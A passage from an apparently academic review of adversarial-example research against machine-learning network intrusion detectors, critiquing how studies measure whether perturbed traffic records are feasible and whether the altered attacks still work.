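Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, measured how often standard attacks produce impossible records. The study trained a small neural network on each of three datasets, used seven attacks to alter the malicious test records, and ran three checks on the results:

- Does any value lie outside the range found in the original test data?
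- Does any yes-or-no feature have a value other than 0 or 1?
- Does the record belong to several categories at once, such as both TCP and UDP?

The table gives the results for NSL-KDD. After one-hot encoding, each record has about 121 columns, scaled from 0 to 1. The table includes the L0, L2 and L∞ versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The JSMA attack changes only a few influential features.

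| Attack | Mean L0 | Mean L∞ | Outside range | Impossible yes-or-no value | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 120.99 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 120.94 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 120.99 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 13.85 | 0.47 | 99.38% | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 16.96 | 0.06 | 73.70% | 75.46% | 28.26% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 3.74 | 0.85 | 70.27% | 58.01% | 0.24% |
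| JSMA | 2.32 | 0.18 | 0.01% | 31.93% | 31.02% |

DeepFool made the smallest changes by L∞, yet every one of its records failed all three checks. JSMA's mean L∞ was more than three times as large, but far fewer of its records failed. On the other two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, DeepFool's mean L∞ was only 0.01, and every record still failed all three checks.

Attacks that changed few columns tended to break fewer rules in this table, so L0 looks like a better guide here, but the pattern doesn't hold on CIDDS-001. The L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 1.1 columns on average there, and 99.74% of its records had an impossible yes-or-no value. JSMA changed 2.01 columns, and only 0.67% of its records had one. The difference came from which columns changed, and L0 doesn't record that.

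Some of the impossible values are easy to recognise. In one NSL-KDD record, the destination sent back −200 megabytes. A UNSW-NB15 record had a time-to-live of 474, but packets store that number in eight bits, so it can't exceed 255. A connection in CIDDS-001 lasted −22 seconds. Small changes to the scaled features can produce such values. If the largest transfer in a dataset were 2 gigabytes, a drop of 200 megabytes would be a scaled change of 0.1.

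The study's set-up inflates some of these failure rates. Merzouk ran all seven attacks without clipping, the usual step that moves values back into the permitted range. Clipping would have removed the negative durations and byte counts. The range check also rejects flows that could easily exist, such as one with more packets than any flow in the test data. But a record with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in its three protocol columns would be invalid even with clipping and a looser range check.

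The checks are also too lenient in one respect. Merzouk describes a fourth criterion, that the features must make sense together, but does not count violations of it. A record that combines SSH with UDP would violate it, because SSH runs over TCP. The thesis suggests looking for such rules in a table of correlations between features. This could turn up candidate rules, but a strong correlation in the dataset may not hold for all real traffic.

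Attacks do not always produce impossible records. On CIDDS-001, at least 98.6% of the records JSMA altered passed all three checks, while the network's detection rate fell from 99.52% to 0.47%. Nobody counted semantic errors, however, so the share of those records that real packets could produce is unknown.

FGSM, BIM and JSMA all reduced detection to almost the same rate on each dataset, although JSMA works quite differently from the other two. On NSL-KDD, the rate was 74.20% before the attacks and about 25.80% after them. These add up to 100%, as do the rates on the other datasets. Merzouk doesn't explain this pattern. Most likely, the attacks reversed every classification, including those of malicious records that the network had already missed. If so, about a quarter of the altered NSL-KDD records had evaded detection before they were altered, and the attacks made them detectable.

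Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, also found that up to 80.3% of their adversarial examples were invalid because the attacks ignored numerical and categorical limits. That figure is a maximum, and Merzouk's figures range from 0% to 100% depending on the attack, the dataset and the check. Apruzzese (2022) observes that most papers on attacks against intrusion detectors don't discuss how realistic the attacks are, so a reader can't assume that a given study has dealt with the problem.

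### Possible traffic that no longer does its job

An attack can work only if its traffic is valid, meaning that the traffic could exist, but validity doesn't guarantee that the attack works. For example, a flood slowed to one packet a minute is valid traffic, but it won't overwhelm a server.

Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, treat keeping the traffic valid and keeping it malicious as separate aims. They say existing tools often break network constraints or change what the malicious traffic does, and they designed their method to preserve "both validity and maliciousness". It leaves some features unchanged, alters the others, and then returns those to an allowed region. These precautions are sensible, but they act on feature vectors. A record can keep the typical feature values of a password-guessing attack even if the packets behind it no longer contain any passwords.

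Pierazzi and colleagues treat a real object z and its altered version z′ as having the same function if they give the same result on every test in a chosen set. They rely on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. The verdict therefore depends on which tests are chosen. For a network scan, a good test might compare the devices that each version finds. For a flood attack, it might check whether the target still answers its users.

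(Their use of "valid" is broader than the one here. They apply it to a change only if the result also keeps its function, looks plausible to a human inspector and survives ordinary processing such as filtering.)

### Feature distance and the cost of changing traffic

The best evidence that feature distance reflects something real about traffic comes from an experiment by Han and colleagues. They took 10,000 feature vectors from the traffic of Mirai, malware that turns household devices into a botnet, and paired each with ten target vectors at Euclidean distances between 100 and 1,000. A program then altered the packets to bring their features as close to the target as it could. The researchers measured the cost of the alteration as

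cost = T′/T + V′/V,

where T and V are the duration and volume of the original traffic, and T′ and V′ are those of the altered traffic. Unchanged traffic would have a cost of 2.

Targets further away generally took more delay or extra traffic to reach. The Pearson correlation between distance and this overhead was 0.8664, so a straight line would account for about 75% of the variation in overhead. This supports the researchers' aim of using nearby targets to save effort.

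However, the correlation covers only part of the experiment. Han and colleagues kept a pair only if the altered traffic had closed more than 70% of the gap to its target, and they don't report how many of the 100,000 pairs qualified. The correlation therefore leaves out targets that are very close to the original but that no packets can approach, which are the cases where a small distance is most misleading.

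The test also used a single botnet dataset and no distances below 100, so it provides little evidence about the small perturbations that most papers report. The program searched for traffic with features near the target, and a different search might have found traffic equally near it that needed less time or volume. Adding the time and volume ratios also treats a doubling of time as equal to a doubling of volume, although an attacker may care about only one of them.

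The size of a change doesn't show whether an attack still works, because a small change can break the attack and a large one can leave it intact. Han and colleagues tested this separately by replaying original and altered traffic on simulated networks. The table gives the results for three of their six attacks.

| Attack | What the researchers counted | Original | Altered | Time, original | Time, altered | Increase |
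|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | Open devices found | 8 | 8 | 0.795 s | 2.364 s | 197% |
| Port scan | Open ports found | 3 | 3 | 6.55 s | 26.89 s | 310% |
| Password guessing | Passwords tried | 60 | 60 | 2.83 s | 11.26 s | 298% |

The altered botnet scan took almost three times as long but reached the same eight devices. A limit that allowed duration to change by only a few per cent would have excluded all three altered attacks, so an attack can still work without staying close to its original timing. The paper gives no feature distances for these runs, so this conclusion relies on the change in duration.

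It is harder to judge whether an altered flood still works, because that depends on the target's capacity, which the feature vector doesn't contain. In one denial-of-service attack, the alteration cut bandwidth by 39%. In another, it cut bandwidth from 107 to 68 megabits per second, or by 36%. Han and colleagues count both attacks as preserved because the reductions stayed within the limits they had set for the attacker. But a server that can handle 50 megabits per second would fail under either version of the second attack, while one that can handle 80 would fail only under the original.

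The paper states that the attack's effect stayed the same in every case, but the researchers measured it directly only for the two scans. For password guessing, they didn't know the correct password, so they counted attempts instead. For the two floods and a fuzzing attack, which bombards a program with malformed input, they didn't have enough information about the target to simulate the damage.

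### Scores for length, timing and rate

*PLAA*, published in June 2026, argues that an Lp distance is a poor limit on changes to malicious traffic, because obeying network protocols matters more than resembling the original. It calculates flow statistics from a sequence of packet descriptions, so the statistics are consistent with each other (for example, the mean never exceeds the maximum). This consistency doesn't show that a receiving computer would accept every packet.

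It also sets different requirements for different attacks. A slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a server with incomplete requests, needs a low traffic rate, while password guessing and scanning need a high one. Attacks that exploit a flaw with one malicious request need particular content, and their rate hardly matters. These requirements are a better guide to whether an attack still works than a single distance for all traffic would be.

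To compare the altered traffic with the original, *PLAA* uses three scores:

length score = average of ½ [ (p′ − p)/p + (h′ − h)/h ]

time score = average of |t′ − t| / t

rate score = average of |s′ − s| / s

p is a packet's payload length, h its header length, t the gap between packets and s the traffic rate. A dash marks the altered value. A score of 0.5 means an average change of 50%. The formulas need an extra rule for packets without a payload, such as simple acknowledgements, because their p is zero.

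The table shows the lowest and highest average scores across six intrusion detectors, for altered traffic that evaded detection. "Generic" is the dataset's name for another group of attacks, which *PLAA* describes as password cracking.

| Attack | Length | Time | Rate | Rate the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | 0.21–0.35 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.33–0.63 | Low |
| Password guessing | 0.35–0.57 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.40–0.76 | High |
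| Generic | 0.28–0.51 | 0.27–0.54 | 0.14–0.39 | High |
| Scanning | 0.45–0.75 | 0.46–0.82 | 0.27–0.39 | High |
| Fuzzing | 0.14–0.21 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.05–0.28 | High |

The slow denial-of-service attack changed least in timing, but its rate still changed by 33% to 63%. *PLAA* explains that the alterations could only lengthen packets, which raised the rate, and this attack depends on a low rate. It is unclear whether the increase stops the attack from working, since a very low rate may still be very low after rising by half. The score does not specify how much change would stop it.

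Password guessing is supposed to be fast, but *PLAA* suggests that slowing it down helped it evade detection. The reported numbers fit that explanation poorly. Against one detector, the gaps between packets changed by only 13% on average and the packets grew longer, while the rate changed by 76%. Longer packets at similar intervals would normally raise the rate. A slower attack could produce these figures only if a few long pauses accounted for most of the delay.

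The rate score can't show whether the traffic is still possible and the attack still works, because it uses the absolute value of the change. A 50% rise and a 50% fall both score 0.5, although one may help an attack and the other may ruin it.

Even when the direction is known, a large score doesn't show that the attack failed. In Han and colleagues' test, the altered password-guessing run took 11.26 seconds instead of 2.83. If the amount of data stayed the same, its rate fell by 75%, about as large a change as the worst password-guessing score in *PLAA*. But the run still tried all 60 passwords, and the number of passwords tried measures that attack's function more directly than bytes per second.

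So the three scores still measure distance from the original, but in units that are easier to interpret. *PLAA* says that its altered traffic keeps the meaning of the original attacks, but acknowledges that its evaluation relied heavily on datasets. To support that claim, changes of this size would need to be tested against a working target, as the replayed scans were.

### Constraints that still allow impossible traffic

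Atif and Ali are more cautious about their results in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (September 2026). They moved 15,000 malicious records part of the way towards the average benign record, allowing 23 of the 29 features to change, and measured how well two detectors still recognised them. The F1 score of XGBoost, a detector based on decision trees, fell from 0.997 to 0.619 when the records had moved a fifth of the way.

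They imposed four constraints on the altered records:

- No value could be negative.
- Packet and byte counts had to be whole numbers.
- Retransmitted bytes could not exceed total bytes.
- Six categorical features, including the protocol, had to stay the same.

These rules would have prevented several of the errors in Merzouk's records, such as the negative durations and the mixtures of TCP and UDP. But Atif and Ali state that the constraints don't guarantee that an attacker could produce the altered flows in a real network. They claim only to have ruled out obviously infeasible changes.

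A modified record can pass basic checks and still describe impossible traffic. Suppose a malicious flow has 1,000 bytes, a duration of 1 second and a rate of 1,000 bytes per second, while the average benign record has 9,000 bytes, a duration of 3 seconds and a rate of 3,000 bytes per second. The record halfway between them has 5,000 bytes, a duration of 2 seconds and a rate of 2,000 bytes per second. It has no negative values, its byte count is a whole number and its protocol hasn't changed, but its rate should be 2,500 bytes per second.
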